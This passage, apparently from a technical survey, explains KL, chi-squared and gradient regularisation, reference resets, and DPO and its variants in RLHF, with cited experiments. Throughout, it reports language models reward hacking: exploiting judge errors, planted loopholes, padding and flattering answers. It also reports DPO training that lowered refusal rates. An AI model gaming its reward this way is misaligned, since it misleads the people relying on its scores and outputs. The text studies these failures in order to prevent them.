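The practical objection applies even without unusual errors. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows that the penalty keeps equally rewarded responses in the same proportions as in the reference model. So if a right answer and a wrong one receive the same reward, the reference model's mistakes remain.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a very small transformer, which has 101,706 parameters and multiplies two digits between 2 and 9. There are only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the model's exact probabilities at every step. For each problem, a program gave a reward of 1 to the correct answer and to one chosen wrong answer. The starting model had already learned to give some of these wrong answers. It was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of its rewarded answers were wrong.

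When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5%, and accuracy rose to 0.978. The check rejected each of these wrong answers on the other 63 problems, and since all problems share the network's parameters, training made each one less likely on every problem. With $\beta = 0.3$, that share didn't fall and accuracy reached only 0.821, averaged over ten runs. If 13% of accepted answers remain wrong, a policy that always passes the check is right only about 87% of the time.

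The result reversed when the reward program accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems. GRPO then raised the share of wrong answers among accepted ones by 66 percentage points, and staying near the reference model would have been better. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only if the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the one training would reach. Their reward came from a program, they planted the errors themselves, and the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate. The experiment shows that the penalty can do this kind of harm, but not how often this happens in large models.

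*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) reports that a KL penalty both helped and harmed Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When a program checked the answers, a penalty with $\beta = 0.05$ lowered the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. But when a small language model judged the answers, the larger model trained without the penalty learned to exploit the judge's errors and finished with an accuracy of 1.9%, compared with 55.5% with the penalty. This helps explain why some developers have dropped the penalty for rewards based on program checks while others still use one.

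### Measuring drift with chi-squared divergence

One alternative keeps the penalty but measures distance with the chi-squared divergence, which uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1$$

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes the chi-squared divergence as a defence against reward hacking, and a variant of DPO called chi-squared preference optimisation also uses it. In the second row of the table above, the policy makes the exploit ten million times more likely. The KL divergence is only 0.15 because it depends on the logarithm of that ratio, which is 16, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

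A policy's gain in average reward over the reference model can't exceed the square root of the product of its chi-squared divergence from that model and the reward's variance under that model. Limiting the divergence therefore limits the gain even when the reward is heavy-tailed, as long as its variance is finite.

The best policy also changes in a useful way. Under the KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under a chi-squared penalty it grows in a straight line:

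$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(1 + \frac{r(x,y) - \bar{r}(x)}{2\beta}\right)$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the reference model's average reward. This holds as long as no probability comes out negative. In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and an exploit, a chi-squared penalty with $\beta = 0.2$ gives them probabilities of 16.6%, 81.9% and 1.5%. The expected true reward is 0.79, while the KL penalty can't do better than about 0.37 at any $\beta$.

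The example favors the method because the good answer was already common. An excellent answer that the reference model gives one time in a thousand would also reach only 1.5%, so the chi-squared penalty limits rare improvements even more than the KL penalty does. It is also hard to estimate from samples, because a few responses with huge ratios can dominate the average.

### Measuring drift inside the reward model

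The KL and chi-squared penalties both compare the probabilities of exact texts, so a policy can incur a large penalty for changes in wording that leave the meaning the same.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead measures drift in the reward model's internal representation of a response. The reward model learns to compress each response into a short list of numbers, keeping what predicts people's preferences and discarding the rest. The supervised model's responses formed a cluster in this representation, and most of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far outside it.

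The penalty is a coefficient times the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response's representation is from the centre of the cluster, adjusted for how much the cluster varies in each direction. A shift of 2 counts as 4 units in a direction where the usual spread is 0.5, but as 1 unit where the spread is 2. The policy can change its wording freely if the representation stays in a familiar region.

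Miao and colleagues tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used GPT-4 to compare the results. On Llama 2 7B, with the same compressed reward model for both penalties, the new penalty beat a KL penalty on 57% of helpfulness prompts and lost on 13%. On harmlessness prompts, it won on 30% and lost on 24.2%, with ties on the rest. The new penalty also had a clear advantage on helpfulness and a smaller one on harmlessness with Mistral and Qwen models.

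GPT-4 both labelled which responses were hacked and gave the final verdicts, so any bias it has could affect both. The penalty also depends on the compressed representation, because hacked responses didn't stand out in the same way in an ordinary reward model. The penalty still measures responses against those of the supervised model, so a new and better kind of answer might count as an outlier.

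### Resetting the reference model

Another option is a *reference reset*, in which the developer replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy every few hundred steps, so the KL divergence starts again from zero. ProRL, a 2025 project on long reinforcement learning runs for reasoning, introduced the technique to stop the penalty from overwhelming the reward.

In theory this only weakens the penalty. Each round multiplies the previous probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so if every round reaches its optimum, $k$ rounds give the same policy as one round with $\beta/k$. In the three-response example, one round at $\beta = 2$ gives a true reward of 0.37. Two rounds lower it to zero, and four rounds lower it to −1.95.

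Ackermann and colleagues got different results in actual training, when they tried resets on models that summarize Reddit posts. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores and measured how often it scored a policy's summary above the reference summary. Resets raised this win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The win rate for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stayed at about 82%.

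Neither a weaker fixed penalty nor one that decreased on the schedule the theory implies matched these results. At about the same proxy reward, the run with resets had a much higher gold score, so the advantage must come from the path training takes. Ackermann and colleagues noticed that the gradient became large after each reset and shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses.

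The gain from resets may be specific to summaries. On a set of general instructions, resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty at 0.5 billion parameters, about the same at 1.5 billion, and worse at 3 billion. Resets also need many more training steps, because resetting as soon as the reward levels off loses much of the benefit.

### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues then dropped the reference model and penalised the size of the gradient directly:

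$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\big\|^2$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters. A large gradient means a small change in the parameters would change the average reward a lot. Penalising it steers training towards broad, flat regions, where such changes have little effect.

Gradient regularisation should reduce reward hacking because it favours flat maxima in parameter space, around which similar responses tend to receive similar proxy rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error. Suppose the true rewards of two similar responses can differ by at most 1. If a fifth of the pairs that the policy produces are similar responses whose proxy rewards differ by more than 3, the reward model's Bradley-Terry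 loss must be at least 0.02 higher than that of the true reward.

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy adds normally distributed noise to an average response. Text is discrete, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two answers. Changing one digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong, so the true reward changes gradually only if the distance reflects meaning. The proof also doesn't cover rewards with flat but incorrect maxima. Ackermann and colleagues know of none, but a steady preference for longer answers might come close.

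In practice, the method computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one set of runs, this increased the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

To compare the methods on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with a learned reward and measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred their answers to reference answers:

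| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The whole process was repeated twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty every time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points, but with the most accurate reward model, resets did best. On the mathematics problems with a language-model judge, the larger policy reached 67.8% with gradient regularisation and 55.5% with the KL penalty.

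These experiments may not have used the best available version of the KL penalty. They put the KL estimate in the loss, and Shah and colleagues found in their experiments that this gave worse models than putting it in the reward. The mathematics experiments also reused the value of $\beta$ from the earlier experiments without further tuning. A fairer comparison could therefore reduce the advantage over the KL penalty.

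*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient regularisation independently and got a less encouraging result. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompts. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularisation and 0.19 with ordinary training. After two passes, it was zero with both. All of the runs also had a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.001), which didn't prevent the collapse. Deng and colleagues were testing a rival method and don't report how strong they made the gradient regularisation, so a better setting might have delayed the collapse.

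### Projecting updates onto trusted directions

The rival method restricts the direction of each update instead of its size. Deng and colleagues found that the main direction of change in the network's weights stayed fairly constant in a run without hacking, but shifted much more between steps 20 and 80 in a run where the model exploited the loophole.

One method begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data and records how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, then identifies the directions of greatest change. During reinforcement learning, the method keeps only the part of each gradient along those directions.

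With 1, 5 or 10 directions, the true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53, while every other method had fallen to zero. One direction kept the policy from fully exploiting the loophole for 400 steps. With 5 or 10 directions, the protection lasted about 200 steps. More directions give the policy more freedom to learn, including to learn the exploit.

This is a large difference, but it comes from the method's own developers, in a preliminary paper on one model and one kind of loophole. The method also needs training data without the loophole, so its users must already know something about the behaviour to avoid. With a learned reward, they often don't. If the task requires skills that the clean examples don't cover, the projection might prevent the policy from learning them.

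### Correcting the reward

All of these methods leave the faulty reward in place. An *ensemble* is meant to make it more reliable by combining the scores of several reward models. The models should agree on familiar text and disagree on unfamiliar text, where their errors differ. Suppose three models score an exploit at 6, 0 and −1, and a good answer at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. The exploit has the higher average, 1.67 to 1.0, but the good answer ranks higher if we take the lowest score for each, 0.9 to −1. Another option is to subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average.

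Miao and colleagues, who didn't develop the ensemble technique, compared ensembles with their own compressed reward model. On helpfulness prompts with Llama 2 7B, the compressed model beat a single ordinary reward model 58.5% of the time and lost 13.9%. Against an ensemble that used the lowest score, it won 44.0% and lost 17.7%. The ensemble was therefore probably better than the single model, although the comparison is indirect.

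In the same results, the KL penalty did well on harmlessness prompts. An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty performed much better against the compressed reward model than any of the ensembles did. With Qwen 2.5 7B, it even beat the compressed reward model without a penalty, by 37.8% to 29.7%.

Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members share. If people's comparisons favour longer answers, every model trained on them may learn the same preference, in which case even the lowest of their scores will be higher for padded answers. Running several large reward models also takes a lot of compute.

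In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for the specific features that a policy exploits. They compare responses from before and after RLHF, train a new reward model to explain the change, and break its score into contributions from individual features. They then take the features that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of hacking, remove them from the reward or penalize them, and continue training. They report that these features identified hacked responses with more than 90% precision, and that the repaired models kept their capabilities to within 3%. The method needs some examples of the problem, so it is better suited to repairing a known fault than to preventing a new one.

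New preference data can reveal unnoticed faults in the reward model. The developer samples responses from the current policy, asks people to compare them and retrains the reward model. In the three-response example, the reference model gives the exploit once in a thousand responses, so the original comparisons may not include it. The policy trained at $\beta = 1$ gives it about 21% of the time, so labellers would see it almost immediately.

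In Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments, continuing to collect labels helped with summaries but not much with simpler tasks. New labels help only if people recognise the exploit as worse. If they prefer flattering responses, as some ChatGPT users apparently did in April 2025, new labels will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

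## DPO: training on a fixed set of comparisons

DPO needs no reward model or new samples, but it starts from the same KL-regularised objective as PPO. With unlimited comparisons of every possible response, the two methods would therefore have the same optimal policy. Real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write, and many of DPO's known failures involve responses missing from the data.

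### Deriving the loss

The formula for the best policy $\pi^*$ under the KL penalty expresses the policy in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues use it the other way round. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The sum $Z(x)$ is still too large to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other therefore removes it:

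$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. With $\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the *implicit reward*, the loss is

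$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \hat{r}(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. For each pair, it requires only the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference model.

Leaving out $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't matter, because this term shifts every reward for a prompt by the same amount. In the earlier example with a dull answer, a good answer and an exploit, the proxy rewards were 0, 1 and 6. At $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards of the best policy are −0.65, 0.35 and 5.35, with the same gaps between them. If people's comparisons favoured the exploit by that much, DPO's optimum would be the same bad policy as PPO's.

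The derivation treats the reference model as the source of the responses. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised model that generated the pairs. When that model isn't available, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference.

### The gradient for one pair

The gradient of the loss shows what each pair does to the policy:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - \hat{r}(x,y_{\text{chosen}})\big)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

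Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The $\sigma$ term weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected response is preferred. Pairs that this reward ranks in the wrong order therefore have more influence than pairs the policy has already learned.

The table below gives the loss and weight for one pair at $\beta = 0.1$. A log-ratio of 4 means the response is $e^4$ (about 55) times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

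| State of the policy | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Gap in implicit reward | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Wrong order | −4 | 6 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| Right order | 4 | −6 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Right order, both less likely | −4 | −14 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Wide gap | 10 | −40 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a loss of 0.693 and a weight of one half. As the policy comes to favor the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does, the pair's weight shrinks and it gradually stops affecting the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weight, which keeps pushing the rejected response down, could make the model's text degenerate.

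The third and fourth rows have the same loss, although the chosen response has become 55 times more likely in the third and 55 times less likely in the fourth. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, which is the same in both rows.

### What β controls, and the IPO alternative

In PPO, $\beta$ multiplies a penalty on KL divergence, which the training code estimates from the policy's own responses. DPO doesn't make this estimate, and its $\beta$ determines how far apart the two log-ratios must be to express a given preference. If people prefer one response 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry gap is 1, and the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by $1/\beta$. This difference is 10 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2 at $\beta = 0.5$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

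Lambert calls the resulting KL distance static because the dataset and $\beta$ determine DPO's optimum before training starts. PPO instead measures the divergence during training and updates the policy in response.

This account of $\beta$ fails when the labels are unanimous. Most datasets contain each pair only once, so the chosen response has won all of its comparisons. At any $\beta$, the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, without reaching a minimum. A reward model trained on the same pair has the same problem in principle. But as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains, fitting a separate reward model also acts as regularisation, which DPO removes.

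Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this. Instead of a Bradley-Terry score, IPO's reward for a response is the probability that it would beat a response from a fixed comparison policy. That reward lies between 0 and 1, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can overwhelm the KL term, as *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) points out. The IPO loss is

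$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. Training aims for a fixed gap of $1/2\tau$, and the gradient reverses if the policy overshoots. For a pair that many people have judged, these are the gaps in log-ratio that minimise each loss when $\beta$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1:

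| Share who prefer the chosen response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 5.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, a fixed target gap of 5 may not be enough to reverse the order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO ranks every pair correctly only if the target gap is large enough to overcome the reference model's preference in each one.

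Early evidence for IPO came from a synthetic problem with a few possible choices, where DPO could overfit and IPO did not, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). But IPO limits only the gap between the two responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither IPO nor DPO keeps the probability of each response close to its reference value. Both responses in a pair can become much less likely while the gap stays at its target.

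Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, also criticise both losses for changing the model's behaviour on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. The gap is zero for every pair at the start of training, and with almost any set of labels, moving it away from zero lowers the loss. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time and the reference model already gives A 73% of the time. DPO at $\beta = 1$ would raise A to 88%. Hu and colleagues count this as a failure because their ideal policy reflects the spread of human preferences. PPO with an accurate reward model would also aim for 88%, so this problem comes from the objective that the two methods share.

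### Responses missing from the data

Because DPO puts no penalty on fresh samples, only the responses in the dataset restrain the policy. Suppose that the comparisons in the earlier example include the dull and good answers but never the exploit, and that people prefer the good answer 73% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, these three policies all have the same DPO loss, which is the lowest possible:

| Dull | Good | Exploit | KL divergence | Expected true reward |
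|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.2% | 53.7% | 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| 23.1% | 26.9% | 50% | 2.8 | −0.73 |
| 4.6% | 5.4% | 90% | 5.9 | −1.75 |

The good answer is 1.16 times as likely as the dull one in every row, and the loss depends only on this ratio. A KL penalty would be almost 50 times as large for the last policy as for the first.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use a more extreme case to argue that DPO has solutions that PPO doesn't. They consider three responses and a dataset with one comparison, in which the first beats the second:

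| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy with the lowest DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| KL-regularised solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first response with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is zero when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$. The policy can therefore reach zero loss while giving the third response, which nobody has judged, 90% of the time and reducing the preferred response from 50% to 10%. The KL-regularised solution only rescales the reference probabilities, so it would keep the third response's probability at zero.

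From this, Xu and colleagues conclude that the policies PPO could reach, using any reward model that fits the comparisons, are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. The word "proper" depends on the reference model giving a response a probability of exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so no response is impossible. Any policy that minimises the DPO loss and gives every response some probability then has implicit rewards that fit the comparisons. If a reward model's scores equal those implicit rewards, its KL-regularised optimum is the same policy. In theory, PPO could therefore reach that policy too, if the reward model's scores for unseen responses were wrong in exactly the same way.

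In PPO, the KL penalty still provides some protection when the reference probability is very small. If the third response had a reference probability of one in a trillion, the policy that gives it 90% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 25. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty would be about 2.5 points of reward. PPO would lead to this policy only if the reward model greatly overrated the third response, whereas the DPO loss is the same whether or not the policy favors that response.

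The counterexample also shows only what the loss allows. If each response had its own adjustable score, training from the reference model would change only the scores of the compared responses. In the earlier example, the exploit's probability would then rise from 0.10% to 0.11%. In a real model, responses share the network's parameters, so changing the probabilities of two responses also changes those of others.

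Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. The comparisons covered only some of the possible responses, and the reference model gave the unseen ones some probability. DPO raised the probability of some unseen responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some of them, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low. This is better evidence than the counterexample because it doesn't rely on a zero probability, although the shift is much smaller and the setting is far simpler than text.

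*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* traces the problem to having far fewer comparisons than possible responses, which lets the policy change in many ways without affecting the loss. In the paper's three-response example, one comparison favours the first response and another favours the second. Any policy that keeps the two equally likely minimises the loss, including policies that almost always give the third. The paper also describes training a small recurrent network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a single comparison. The trained network gave a substantial share of its probability to sequences outside the data, whether the method was DPO, IPO or SLiC, a related method that stops pushing a pair apart once the gap reaches a set margin.

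### When the chosen response becomes less likely

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall even though training reduces the loss, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The displacement is harmless if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, but it can also go to responses with the opposite meaning.

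Their simplest experiments used one prompt and answers of a single token. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They trained three models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred answers and then with DPO on one comparison. The figures below give the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Comparison | Probability of the chosen token | Some tokens that gained |
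|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A simplified model shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes". Suppose that increasing one number inside the network by 1 raises the log-score of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2. The increase raises "No" relative to "Never", so DPO pushes the number up. If the model starts at 5% "Yes", 85% "No" and 10% "Never", an increase of 2 changes these to 76%, 24% and 0.4%. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, though the model now usually gives the wrong answer, "Yes".

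In a real network, each token has an output vector of many numbers instead of one. Razin and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about training, that DPO raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share. The difference may have little to do with the chosen token, or may point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

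For longer responses, displacement also depends on the network's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes from the text so far in order to predict the next token. Let $H_{\text{chosen}}$ and $H_{\text{rejected}}$ be the sums of these vectors over each response. Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_{\text{chosen}} \cdot H_{\text{rejected}} - \|H_{\text{chosen}}\|^2$$

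In experiments with sets of 512 pairs, training on pairs with higher CHES scores caused a larger drop in the probability of the chosen responses, while training on the pairs with the lowest scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drop.

In their most serious result, DPO training meant to make models refuse unsafe prompts made them refuse less often. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to unsafe prompts, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a second model chose between them. Although no pair favoured complying over refusing, DPO on this data lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

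Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response, also prevented the drop but raised the refusal rate less. Displacement also occurred with IPO, which fits the objection that IPO's target controls only the gap. The safety experiments covered two small models and one narrow goal, so they show that DPO can undo safety training but not how often this happens with a mixed dataset.

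A drop in the chosen response's probability isn't always a fault, however. The log-ratio averaged over responses drawn from the reference model equals minus the forward KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. If the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, any policy that differs from it on those prompts must make them less likely on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that summaries improved at first as the chosen responses became less likely, and worsened only after a certain point. Razin and colleagues also think that displacement is often harmless in general instruction training, where DPO has worked well. A falling log-probability is therefore a reason to check the policy's outputs, but not enough on its own to reject the run.

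### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate proxy score to watch, but over-optimisation can still appear as a fall in quality as the policy moves further from the reference model. The fullest study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. It trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of $\beta$ and saved four intermediate versions during one pass through the data. GPT-4 then judged how often each policy's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

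For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak constraint typically reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. Even one full pass through the data may therefore be too much training.

The smallest model did worst. At the same settings, it drifted further from the reference model than the larger ones did, and it started to over-optimise almost immediately. In the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, policy size made little difference. This could be because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model, although the two studies also used different models and measures of quality.

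IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods and generally had a lower KL divergence at the same setting. It showed little or no decline with the largest model. These results support the idea of a fixed target gap, but they come from one main task and from models that are very small by current standards.

The study also found that the decline is hard to detect. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the pairs had much relationship with the win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both. Developers therefore can't use the usual training curves to choose the best version of a policy. They need to generate responses and judge them, which requires some of the sampling that DPO was supposed to avoid, though much less than PPO does.

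The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO described these curves with about half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence did about as well. The curves therefore resemble PPO's mainly in that they rise and then fall, and the formula's fit isn't good evidence that the same equation governs both.

### Correcting for length

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes add up in long responses. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02, the log-ratio of a 100-token response increases by 2 and that of a 500-token response by 10. This makes it easy for the policy to fit comparisons in which the longer response tends to win. In the Reddit experiments, length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models with smaller KL budgets.

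One remedy, length normalisation, divides the log-probability of a response by its number of tokens, so both responses in this example would have an average of 0.02. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two early alternatives to RLHF that do this, RRHF and PRO, which train on rankings of several responses. But the derivation of DPO needs the log-probability of the whole response. Dividing by length breaks the link between DPO and the KL-regularised objective, so $\beta$ no longer has the meaning it had in that objective.

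A second remedy keeps the sum and adds a correction for the difference in length. In the Reddit experiments, this improved the win rate after adjusting for length, but over-optimisation remained and may have got worse. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, also found mixed results with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model trained on conversations. The correction raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 81.8% to 83.9% with a reward model as judge, but lowered it from 71.1% to 58.0% with GPT-4 as judge. One or both judges may have been biased towards longer or shorter responses.

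### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL divergence is too weak to prevent overfitting in offline training. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), combines it with the chi-squared divergence. The change to DPO takes one line. If $z$ is a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, DPO's implicit reward is $\beta \log z$ and χPO's is

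$$\hat{r} = \beta\,(z + \log z)$$

The extra $z$ discourages large increases over a response's reference probability. Suppose that people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the rejected response keeps its reference probability. DPO would make the chosen response about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, if its reference probability was low enough to allow that. χPO would produce the same gap in implicit reward by making it about 9 times as likely.

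Huang and colleagues call this pessimism in the face of uncertainty. A response that the reference model rarely gives will rarely appear in data sampled from it, so the comparisons provide little evidence about that response. The chi-squared term stops the policy from relying heavily on such responses. They prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data covers the good policy they compare its result with. The data doesn't have to cover every policy that training might reach.

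The proof can't rule out every failure. When a response's probability falls, $z$ approaches zero and $z + \log z$ is almost the same as $\log z$, so χPO can still satisfy a comparison by making the rejected response extremely unlikely. In the counterexample from Xu and colleagues, the policy that gives the unseen response 90% of the time also minimises the χPO loss. That example has only one comparison and three responses, which is too little data for the guarantee to help.

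In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided over-optimisation on summaries at a weak setting of $\beta = 0.01$. Performance declined for DPO, DPO with an added supervised term and DPO with a length correction. On conversations at $\beta = 0.05$, however, χPO won 67.2% of comparisons against the chosen responses, as judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 71.1%. χPO's extra restraint seems to help most when the ordinary constraint is too weak.

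### Reweighting old comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues start from the difference between the responses in the dataset and those that the policy now writes. Let $\rho$ be the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected log-ratio. Near the start of training, the DPO loss for one pair is approximately

$$0.693 - \frac{\beta\rho}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

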